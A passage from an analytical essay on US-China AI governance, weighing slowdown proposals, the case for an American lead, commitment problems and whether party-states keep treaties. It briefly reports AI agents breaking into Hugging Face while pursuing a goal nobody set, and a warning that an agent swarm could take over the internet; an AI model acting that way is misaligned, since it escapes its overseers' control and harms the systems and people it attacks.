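
The letter asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. This is good evidence that people who build these systems take the danger seriously, but we can infer little from it about China, since the companies Nolan names are all American or American-owned.

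IFP examined the letter's claims and found evidence that AI is taking over more AI research. It found much less certainty about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It also called "pacing" vague and proposed a narrower meaning. Governments would set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. They would encourage developers who crossed those thresholds to move staff and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. Under this proposal, progress could still be much faster than it is today.

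IFP recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their dialogue to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research, and to discuss which verification technologies they would use and where. It points out that American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work with China's on guidelines and verification. These are modest requests that the existing talks could take up at once. But guidelines alone would not bind anyone, and IFP notes that each side might claim to be managing the risks without giving up any advantage.

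### The positions of Chinese officials and scientists

Chinese officials treat AI governance as a matter for all countries. On 26 July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan covers risk assessment and safety as well as computing infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries, but it sets no ceiling on training. When Xi Jinping opened the conference a year later, he again called for a global effort and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, according to Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says Xi's proposals showed the way to a collective international response.

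Unlike a council of two, a broad organisation would give developing countries a voice, and it might also win support for China against American technology controls. But a strict ceiling would probably be harder to agree on, because many more governments would have to accept it.

China's official complaints about the United States concern blocs and sanctions. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reports that in August the ministry rejected American demands that countries choose a side in AI, and urged everyone to abandon zero-sum thinking and respect each nation's digital sovereignty. After American officials threatened sanctions over distillation (training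 a model on the outputs of a better one), China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was politicising technology and punishing Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

These objections do not rule out an equal limit on both countries, but they weigh heavily against a slowdown on American terms, in which China would hold back its developers while Washington kept its chip controls and added sanctions. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the United States was calling for restraint while trying to pull further ahead.

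Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI, though usually in measured terms. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

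Some leading Chinese scientists go much further. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, as the South China Morning Post article notes. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking at the same Security Council meeting as Zhang, warned of human extinction and said that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements from both scientists and officials. MIRI wants a halt and picked the statements because they were encouraging, so they may not be typical. Neither Yao nor Zeng sets Chinese policy, and their warnings don't show that they support MIRI's treaty.

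### What would happen to the American lead

The draft agreement would partly justify both a Chinese critic who said that limits would keep the United States in the lead and an American critic who said that they would give that lead away.

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. The ceiling would make most of that advantage useless for training. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day, so China could train models up to the limit. The research restrictions would stop American companies from pulling ahead with better methods.

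The United States would keep its advantage in running existing models, and it could use the chips it no longer needed for training. China could import chipmaking machines only with American consent, and it might struggle to improve its own factories if catching up with foreign methods counted as restricted research. But the technical body would normally approve sales of finished chips between members, so China could buy chips Washington now withholds. China would gain something from signing but would have to accept a lasting weakness in chipmaking.

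How much the United States would give up by accepting an equal ceiling depends on the value of its lead. Being eight months closer to superintelligence may be extremely valuable if American developers can control it, and an equal ceiling would then be a large concession. The lead has little value if neither country can control superintelligence. In either case, the United States would waste its lead by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after an American pause began.

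IFP's solution is to lengthen the American lead while the talks go on. It thinks tighter chip controls and measures against distillation and theft could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, giving Washington more time and bargaining power. But with a longer lead, the United States would give up more by accepting an equal limit, and China would have more reason to suspect that the talks are meant to keep it behind. The extra time would make AI safer only if American companies spent it on safety, and competition among them gives each a reason not to.

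## The case for securing a democratic lead first

Some American writers would put off any serious bargain with China until the democracies are well ahead. They expect a better agreement then, because China would have little hope of winning. They fear that an agreement between near-equals would collapse as soon as one side saw a chance to get ahead.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He starts by arguing that superintelligence, in the form of billions of automated scientists and engineers each smarter than the best human, might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the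 ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of missile interceptors. If AI systems were rapidly improving their own successors, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

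Aschenbrenner argues that early arms control over AI would be unstable. After the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, a few hidden bombs would have given one side an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would resemble the second case. Each government would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to, so he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

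This is a strong objection to an agreement that stops both countries just short of superintelligence. It is weaker against an agreement with a much lower limit, such as Scher and colleagues' draft, because a government that cheated would start further from superintelligence.

A lead would also give the United States time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would leave hardly any.

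Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China and its other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner thinks that they would agree because they would know they had lost, and that the offer would help prevent a last-minute attack.

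His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and American military strength backed the rules. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, when both had large arsenals, and most of the countries that renounced the bomb had never built one. The treaty is good evidence that rival powers can agree to restrain others, but weak evidence on whether a great power would accept permanent inferiority in return for help.

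### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has turned a version of this argument into a list of policies. Its paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

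Anthropic thinks compute will largely decide between them. It cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On Anthropic's account, Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. It wants Washington to do the following:

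- spend more on enforcing chip controls, and close the gaps that allow smuggling and remote access
- tighten the controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance
- make distillation attacks clearly illegal and help American companies share information about them
- promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers

The Commerce Department's November rules on overseas data centres deal with one of these gaps.

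Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. If Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. With a large lead, Washington could influence Chinese safety practices and would have more to bargain with. Anthropic says engagement is most likely to be productive in that situation, and it calls a lead a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

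Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects the competition to have no end point. That leaves no obvious moment for making an offer, and the paper does not specify how large a lead would be enough. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) asked for "as large of a lead as possible". A government that followed this advice could postpone the bargain indefinitely, since it could always expect better terms with a larger lead. Anthropic also says little about what Beijing would get in return.

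It does support safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime. The two governments set up their dialogue and incident channel when the American lead was only months, so exchanging information evidently does not require a large lead, although agreeing on limits might.

### A slowdown paid for from the lead

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how a group of AI systems can pursue a goal that nobody set them. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a great deal from studying existing models.

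Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

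Amodei argues that in the second step democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and start working at half speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Chinese will catch up after 16 months, when the Americans will have made the progress they would otherwise have made in eight. An eight-month lead therefore allows eight months of delay. For the year or two of delay that Amodei wants, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic asked for in May.

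This is why Amodei's essay about slowing down also calls for chip controls. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

But the United States can't use up its lead on safety work and also keep it for bargaining. If American developers used all of it, their government would have no lead when negotiations with China began, and if they saved half, they would get only half the extra time for safety. A slowdown that China joined would avoid this choice. Amodei accepts that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, KPBS reports in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

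The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese progress could slow as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers benefit from following close behind. They distil American models, copy methods American companies have already tested, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies waited longer before releasing their models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink.

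Those figures are based on a rough relation between compute and ability, and on scarce evidence about distillation. Delaying releases would not slow work inside American companies, where AI is speeding up AI research. According to ChinaTalk, direct limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

Donald Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down, saying this could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. Leavy (2026) made the same objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei (2026) replied to such worries at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backs three bills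 to restrain Chinese AI and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrain. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed this out after the September essay, as Stan reports. Many Chinese models are cheaper, and anyone can download them. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the slowdown plan a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

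Anthropic's conflict of interest is a good reason to check its claims about distillation against other estimates, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right. Aschenbrenner made a similar case without working for Anthropic, and slowing down could cost the company money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors do not seem to have minded, since its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of Amodei's second essay.

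### Doubts about the danger of a Chinese lead

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's May paper with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. The fifth concerns Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws.

| Assumption Ding finds in the paper | His reply |
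|---|---|
| Actions in the next two years will decide the contest | Amodei earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the date keeps moving |
| Armed forces can put new AI abilities to use in weeks | Electricity took decades to change armed forces |
| If the models are equally good, China will adopt them faster | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate |
| Either democracies lead or repression spreads | China could keep pace without entrenching repression worldwide, and American companies use Chinese models too |
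| The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos | This has some validity, but China's rules on reporting software flaws are unclear |
| Chinese developers depend on distillation | Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI, and the company has itself settled a piracy case for $1.5 billion |
| A close race makes developers less responsible | A large American lead may be no safer, and tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation |

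The case depends most on how quickly AI is adopted. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a lead of one or two years is worth much less, and China has time to respond to chip controls by building its own chip industry. Ding's historical evidence is persuasive for weapons and logistics, which need factories, training and new organisations, but less so for hacking, which needs little beyond the model and computers to run it. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

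His reply about distillation doesn't refute the main point, because if ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers do depend heavily on following American work. To support his doubt about the safety of a large lead, he quotes a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of competitors, so it supports him only indirectly.

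Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that one country might have the best model while the other had more robots or better cyber defences. China would also need minerals, energy, factories and trained soldiers to dominate anyone with AI-driven drones, and Bauschard thinks Amodei leaves out these requirements.

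Aschenbrenner fills in some of them, with robot factories and vast numbers of drones, but he is listing things that might become possible. The Gulf War supports Bauschard's argument as much as his, because the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained its troops to use them. A country with a better model would still have to do that work, even if AI made it faster.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. Amodei largely answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they didn't, China could dominate democracies by force. But the same two possibilities exist for the United States, and an American lead would be no protection if American developers lost control of their AI.

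### The temptation to strike first

Goldstein and Salib's warning that a government falling behind may attack first also applies to this plan. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window".

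Aschenbrenner sees this danger too. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", because there will be only a short time to disable a rival's computing clusters before it pulls away for good. But he would offer China his deal only once an American victory was clear, and China's incentive to attack would build before then, while an attack could still change the outcome. If Bauschard is right that turning good models into military power takes time, this dangerous period could be long.

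Anthropic's more moderate goal may not reassure Beijing either. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance". A Chinese planner who agreed with him would see the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants as close to final defeat, even if Americans saw it as time for safety work. China might still hold back, for the reasons Rendall and colleagues give, but the better the plan to secure a lead works, the more the United States relies on that restraint.

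### Why China would have to trust an American promise

Aschenbrenner's plan ends in an agreement, and so does Anthropic's if it works as hoped. Both plans therefore face the commitment problem with the roles reversed. The United States would be the country growing stronger, and China would have to decide whether to accept a promise it could not enforce later.

Suppose the future is worth 100. If China attacks the American AI effort now, it has a 20 per cent chance of taking everything, but the conflict destroys a tenth of the value, so it can expect 18. If it waits until the United States has won, its chance of winning a conflict falls to 1 per cent, which is worth 0.9. The United States promises China a share if it waits, but if the United States breaks that promise, China is left with 0.9.

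| Share the United States promises | How likely China must think it that Washington will keep the promise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90 per cent |
| 25 | 71 per cent |
| 50 | 35 per cent |

The values are invented. If fear of nuclear war reduced the value of attacking to 5, a promise of 25 would need only a 17 per cent chance of being kept. A more generous promise requires less trust, but the United States would have to give up more to keep it and so would have a stronger motive to break it.

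China's nuclear weapons now deter forcible interference in its affairs. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, leaving Beijing with only Washington's promises in place of its deterrent. Elections and courts might make an American government less likely to abuse its power, but China could not count on them to enforce the deal.

The promise of non-interference is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for seeking a lead. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would let a dictator rule forever, with obedient robot police and surveillance of everyone. If the United States shared the technology and left the party alone, it might help bring this about. If it withheld anything that could strengthen the party's rule, China would get fewer benefits than it had expected. In Anthropic's preferred future, American AI makes it harder for authoritarian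 states to violate people's rights, which Beijing would probably call interference.

Some people in China already distrust the likely winners. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply. He is one engineer writing about companies, so his post is little evidence of official policy, but it shows that the worry is more than a government talking point.

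Washington could make its promise easier to believe by handing over something it could not take back, such as the files of advanced models, or by letting China keep enough computing power to recover if the deal collapsed. But Washington would have to do this while China could still hope to win in order to reassure it in time, and would therefore give up part of the lead it was trying to secure.

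## The argument that party-states use agreements only as instruments of power

American critics of a deal with Beijing usually worry more about whether anyone can trust the Chinese Communist Party than about whether China could trust Washington. Many of them argue that party-states enter and keep agreements only while the agreements add to their power. If they are right, a joint laboratory or a cap on AI training would last only until Beijing saw more to gain from ending it.

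Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) make the claim about China outright in *No Substitute for Victory*. Matt Pottinger was Donald Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, and Mike Gallagher chaired the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They accuse Beijing of genocide and of stoking conflict abroad, and conclude that such a government "will never be a reliable partner". Their main precedent is détente, the American effort in the 1970s to ease relations with the Soviet Union. They think Moscow used the calm to arm itself, and they quote the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suggested that Soviet leaders might have seen détente as "their own instrument for inducing complacency in the West".

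They were also unimpressed by the Biden administration's dialogue with China on AI, since Beijing was already using AI to spread propaganda to Americans. Other writers on AI tend to make narrower claims. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined with authoritarianism", as Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School notes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. But a government can build repressive AI and still observe a limit on training. Amodei insists on verification, which gives Beijing's word little weight but does not rule out an agreement. Aschenbrenner's objection to an early treaty depends little on the nature of the party, because he expects either government to be tempted to break out.

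People who claim that party-states use agreements only as instruments of power appeal to communist doctrine, to the lack of domestic checks on party leaders, and to the party's fear for its own survival. These arguments are separate, so any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

### What Lenin, Mao and Xi said

In *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920), Lenin argued against German communists who rejected every compromise. He thought it ridiculous to refuse allies in advance, even "temporary, unstable, vacillating or conditional" ones. He also advised the Germans not to promise to repudiate the Treaty of Versailles. A communist Germany might have to obey the treaty for a time, he wrote, and its chances of repudiating it successfully later would depend partly on the strength of the communist movement abroad. Soviet Russia had endured its own harsh peace with Germany for several months,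 "to the advantage of the revolution". He also called it folly to tell a better-armed enemy whether and when one would fight.

This is very close to an open statement of the instrumental claim. An editor's introduction to Rosmer (1971) complains that anti-communists misquote the pamphlet to prove that Lenin was unscrupulous, and says that he wrote it to win a particular dispute. The context does make Lenin's advice weaker evidence about agreements that a communist government negotiates as an equal, because victors had dictated both treaties and many non-communist Germans also wanted to be rid of Versailles.

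Another much-quoted line, "Words on paper are not equivalent to reality," comes from *On the Chungking Negotiations* (Mao, 1945), a report to party officials on 43 days of talks with the Nationalists, who then ran China's government. Mao was complaining that the Nationalists had sent 800,000 troops against Communist areas while they negotiated, though the line sounds like a confession of bad faith when quoted alone. He went on to tell the officials that "our task is to uphold the agreement".

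Other parts of the speech give sceptics more support. Mao was sure that the two parties would end up fighting, and he valued the agreement partly because it would put the Nationalists in the wrong if they attacked. He had told the Soviet ambassador that he expected the joint communiqué to help "in propaganda if the GMD [the Nationalists] breaks its promises", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Ambassador to China Apollon Petrov and Mao*.

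Mao had also offered to cut his army to 24 or even 20 divisions, yet he insisted that the party keep "every gun and every bullet". He said that his 1.2 million troops could have formed 200 divisions by the Nationalists' standard of fewer than 6,000 men each. The Nationalists would therefore have learned little about his strength by counting divisions. But he wanted to keep the guns because the Nationalists would otherwise have too many, and any weaker side that doubted its rival's promises might have given the same reason. The two sides were at war by the following summer.

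On 5 January 2013, soon after he became party leader, Xi Jinping told the Central Committee that capitalism would fail and socialism would prevail, though only after a long time. How threatening the speech sounds depends partly on the translation. In the official English text, Xi's *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), he prepares the party for "long-term cooperation and rivalry" with capitalist countries and wants China to "win the competitive edge". In Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), Tanner Greer translates these phrases as "cooperation and of conflict" and "have the dominant position". A country that wants a competitive edge could accept an equal agreement more easily than one that wants dominance.

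Pottinger, Johnson and Feith (2022) argue in *Xi Jinping in His Own Words*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, that Beijing deliberately mistranslates many such texts for foreigners. They think Xi is franker in closed speeches to party leaders than in public. The party kept the full 2013 speech secret for six years, so there is good reason to take it seriously. But Xi doesn't recommend breaking agreements in either translation. He tells officials to learn from capitalist countries and concentrate on China's own development. He also repeats Deng Xiaoping's view that building socialism could take dozens of generations, and a leader who thinks he has that long can keep an inconvenient treaty for decades without giving up that goal. In Asia Society's *The World According to Xi Jinping*, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, similarly describes Xi as combining "ideological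 purity with technocratic pragmatism".

These texts show that communist leaders felt free to drop an agreement once they were strong enough, but not that other governments feel less free to do so. Pottinger and Gallagher advise Washington to pursue intensive diplomacy with Beijing only from a position of strength, and they want China to be free of communist rule. A Chinese analyst who read their article the way they read Xi could conclude that Washington would treat any agreement as a step towards removing the Communist Party.

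### What a breach would cost at home

A US president who breaks an agreement may face hostile newspapers, lawsuits, congressional hearings and an election, none of which China's leaders face in the same form. In April 2013 the Central Committee issued an internal directive known as Document No. 9, which Pottinger and colleagues regard as a founding text of Xi's rule. It told officials to stamp out "false ideological trends", including constitutional democracy, civil society and independent journalism.

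The lack of domestic checks would also make a breach easier to hide. If Beijing ordered a company to train a forbidden model in secret, an engineer who objected could not turn to a free press, and the company's owner could not refuse the order. Bequelin recalls that after the authorities suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, in 2020, Ma stayed out of public view for five years. American employees can sign open letters and talk to reporters, though many of them could not do so if the project were classified.

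The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged part of this argument in 2008. She studied audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Weeks argued that leaders can face these penalties without elections, as long as some people at home can act together to punish the leader, dislike seeing him back down, and have a power to punish him that foreigners can see. Senior officials in many one-party states meet those conditions, because their careers do not depend on one man. When she compared how foreign governments responded to threats in military disputes, democracies had no clear advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included personal dictatorships, where officials could not easily remove the leader.

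Weeks's finding rules out the view that autocrats never answer to anyone, but it gives only limited reassurance that China would keep an AI agreement, because she studied threats rather than promises. Party officials who would punish a leader for giving way to the Americans might still approve if he broke an agreement with them. China has also moved towards the kind of rule in which she found the weakest checks on leaders. Pottinger and colleagues describe how Xi took a third term at the 2022 party congress and replaced his predecessor's allies in the Politburo with his own loyalists.

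Bequelin points to a different kind of accountability. He argues that Chinese people hold the party responsible for what AI does to society because it claims to lead everything, whereas Western governments can blame markets or technological change. If the party would be blamed for an AI disaster, it has a reason to keep an agreement that helps prevent one. That reason would not apply to the parts of a deal that mainly protect Americans, such as a promise not to use shared chips for weapons.

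### What the party fears

The argument from motive is that Chinese leaders see free societies as a standing threat to their rule, so they could never settle for lasting equality with the United States. Xi's 2013 speech gives this some support. He said that hostile forces at home and abroad were attacking the party's history in order to overthrow the party, and that the Soviet party had collapsed after disowning its past. Pottinger and colleagues add an internal textbook for senior officers that quotes Xi calling the struggle with Western countries "irreconcilable". They conclude that his "explicit objective" is a new world order with Beijing at the top. The passages they quote call for a new order but don't explicitly put China in charge of it, so "explicit" is too strong.

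Pottinger and Gallagher go further in a reply to their critics, where they argue that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable. They draw on the historian Richard Pipes, who wrote in 1984 that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only through failure and worry about its ability to govern. If they are right, giving China payments, models or chips would make the party richer and more confident, and so more likely to break an agreement, whereas supporters of benefit sharing hope it would give China a reason to stay in one.

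Critics answered the original article in *What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues. Paul Heer, formerly the top Asia analyst in American intelligence, argues that Beijing has spent decades seeking a stable world so that it can deal with its problems at home, and that its leaders know they could not impose their system on everyone else. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, makes a more damaging point. He writes that if Beijing concluded that Washington wanted total victory, "it would have little reason to exercise restraint." The party would then break agreements for the reason Pottinger and Gallagher expect, which is a belief that Americans mean to destroy it, but their own policy would have helped create that belief.

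With AI, the party's fear for its survival can also be a reason to keep an agreement as well as to evade one. The party would probably evade an agreement that opened China to foreign newspapers, because it would threaten the party's control, but an agreement that kept AI from escaping human control would protect the party along with everyone else. Inspections fall somewhere in between, because they could help prevent a disaster but would let foreigners into sensitive sites and perhaps let them interview Chinese researchers. The argument from motive is therefore a better guide to which terms Beijing would resist than to whether it would keep an agreement.

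One can accept part of the claim without rejecting diplomacy, as Doshi does. In his book *The Long Game*, he wrote that China had "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions", a line that Pottinger and Gallagher quote against him. But he still favours talks on specific issues, backed by American strength, because they can correct misunderstandings and reduce the risk of escalation. An agreement can be worth having for that purpose even if one expects the other side to abandon it eventually.

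### Why "only" needs a comparison

Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, think every government keeps agreements only while they serve its interests, because no world authority can make it do otherwise. The claim that party-states use agreements only as instruments of power is therefore specific to party-states only if it also means that democracies behave differently.

The argument about courts and voters assumes that democratic leaders also act from self-interest, keeping agreements because they would be penalized for breaking them, whether or not they also think it right to keep promises. Suppose that breaking an AI limit would gain either government 10 points and that foreign retaliation would take away 7. If voters, courts and newspapers took away another 5, a democratic government would lose 2 points overall by breaking the limit. A party leadership that lost only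 1 point at home would gain 2 overall. But it too would keep the limit if foreign governments could raise their penalty above 9, so a lack of domestic checks is a reason for stronger enforcement and not necessarily for refusing to sign.

Voters may also want their government to leave the agreement. If they would give it a reward worth 4 for breaking the limit, only a foreign penalty above 14 would keep it in. This possibility is central to the Chinese counter-charge that the United States walks away from agreements when they no longer suit it. Chinese officials have long made that accusation, and they can cite many examples.

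| Agreement | Purpose | American withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | To limit American and Soviet missile defences | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | To limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | Trump left in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying |
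| Paris Agreement, 2015 | To limit global warming through national plans | Trump left in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026 |

None of these presidents obviously lost support at the polls for withdrawing. Americans re-elected Bush in 2004. Trump had campaigned against the Iran and Paris agreements before he first took office, so keeping them would have meant breaking promises to his voters. China was a party to the Iran agreement, which the United States abandoned less than three years after joining it.

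Pottinger and Gallagher cite another case in arguing that détente failed. Jimmy Carter's team negotiated SALT II, a treaty with Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, but Congress had lost faith in Soviet sincerity and did not ratify it. Americans can reasonably see this as a legislature doing its job, but to Moscow it meant that an American president's signature was not final. Congress could also decline to ratify an AI treaty.

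The American withdrawals are strong evidence against the view that democracies keep agreements that no longer serve their interests. They are weaker evidence that the two countries are equally risky partners, because they were all public. Bush left the ABM Treaty through its exit clause, which gave Moscow six months to prepare. The main fear about an AI limit is that one side will secretly break it, and a party-state that controls its press and its companies is better placed to do so. However, public notice would not help China much if the United States was already far ahead when it left.

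### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the instrumental claim is that no agreement binds a party-state, so Beijing signs to gain time or good publicity and then does what it would have done anyway. Pottinger and Gallagher's "never" comes close to this version. The weak version is that Beijing will accept real restraint, but only while the rewards for staying in and the penalties for leaving outweigh what it could gain by breaking the agreement. Lenin's advice on Versailles fits the weak version better, since he expected a communist Germany to obey a treaty it hated until it was strong enough to stop. The two versions and the realist view each predict a different record of compliance.

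| View | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| No agreement binds a party-state | It never gives up anything valuable because of an agreement, and complies only where it would have acted the same way without one |
| Agreements bind a party-state while they pay | It accepts costly limits for long periods, and its breaches follow a gain in strength, a loss of benefits or a gap in monitoring |
| All states behave this way | Democracies break or leave agreements under the same conditions and about as often |

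One clear case of a party-state giving up something valuable to keep an agreement would refute the strong version, but such cases are easy to dispute. Doshi cites Xi's 2023 meeting with Biden, after which Beijing acted to reduce the flow of chemicals used to make the drug fentanyl and restored some military talks. Pottinger and Gallagher call China's recent concessions minor and tactical. They have a point about the talks, since Beijing only restored what it had itself suspended. The action on chemicals is somewhat better evidence, because it went beyond an earlier deal with the Trump administration. But it does not show how Beijing would treat a limit on something as valuable as advanced AI.

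The weak version has the opposite problem, since it can explain too much. If China keeps an agreement for 30 years, a sceptic can always say that China still benefits from it. A fair test requires judging in advance when a breach would be advantageous, then seeing whether one happens. The comparison with democracies has to include secret violations as well as public withdrawals, or the more secretive government will look better than it is.

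The versions of this argument lead to different policies on AI. If no agreement binds Beijing, Washington should sign only agreements whose breach would do it little harm, such as the incident channel. If Beijing keeps agreements for as long as they benefit it, a limit on training could work, provided that inspectors could detect cheating early and the benefits arrived gradually, so that China always had something to lose by leaving. Handing over the files of advanced models at the start would be a poor arrangement, because China could keep them after breaking the agreement. But gradual benefits would leave China dependent on Washington's good faith, and a transfer that Washington could not reverse might persuade China to trust an American promise.

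## How far China and other autocracies keep their agreements

If no agreement can bind a party-state, autocracies should break their promises much more often than democracies. Political scientists have looked for this difference in large datasets, mainly on military alliances and monetary policy, and disagree about whether it exists. These studies provide very little evidence about China itself, so any judgment about China has to rest mostly on its own record.

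### Alliances in wartime

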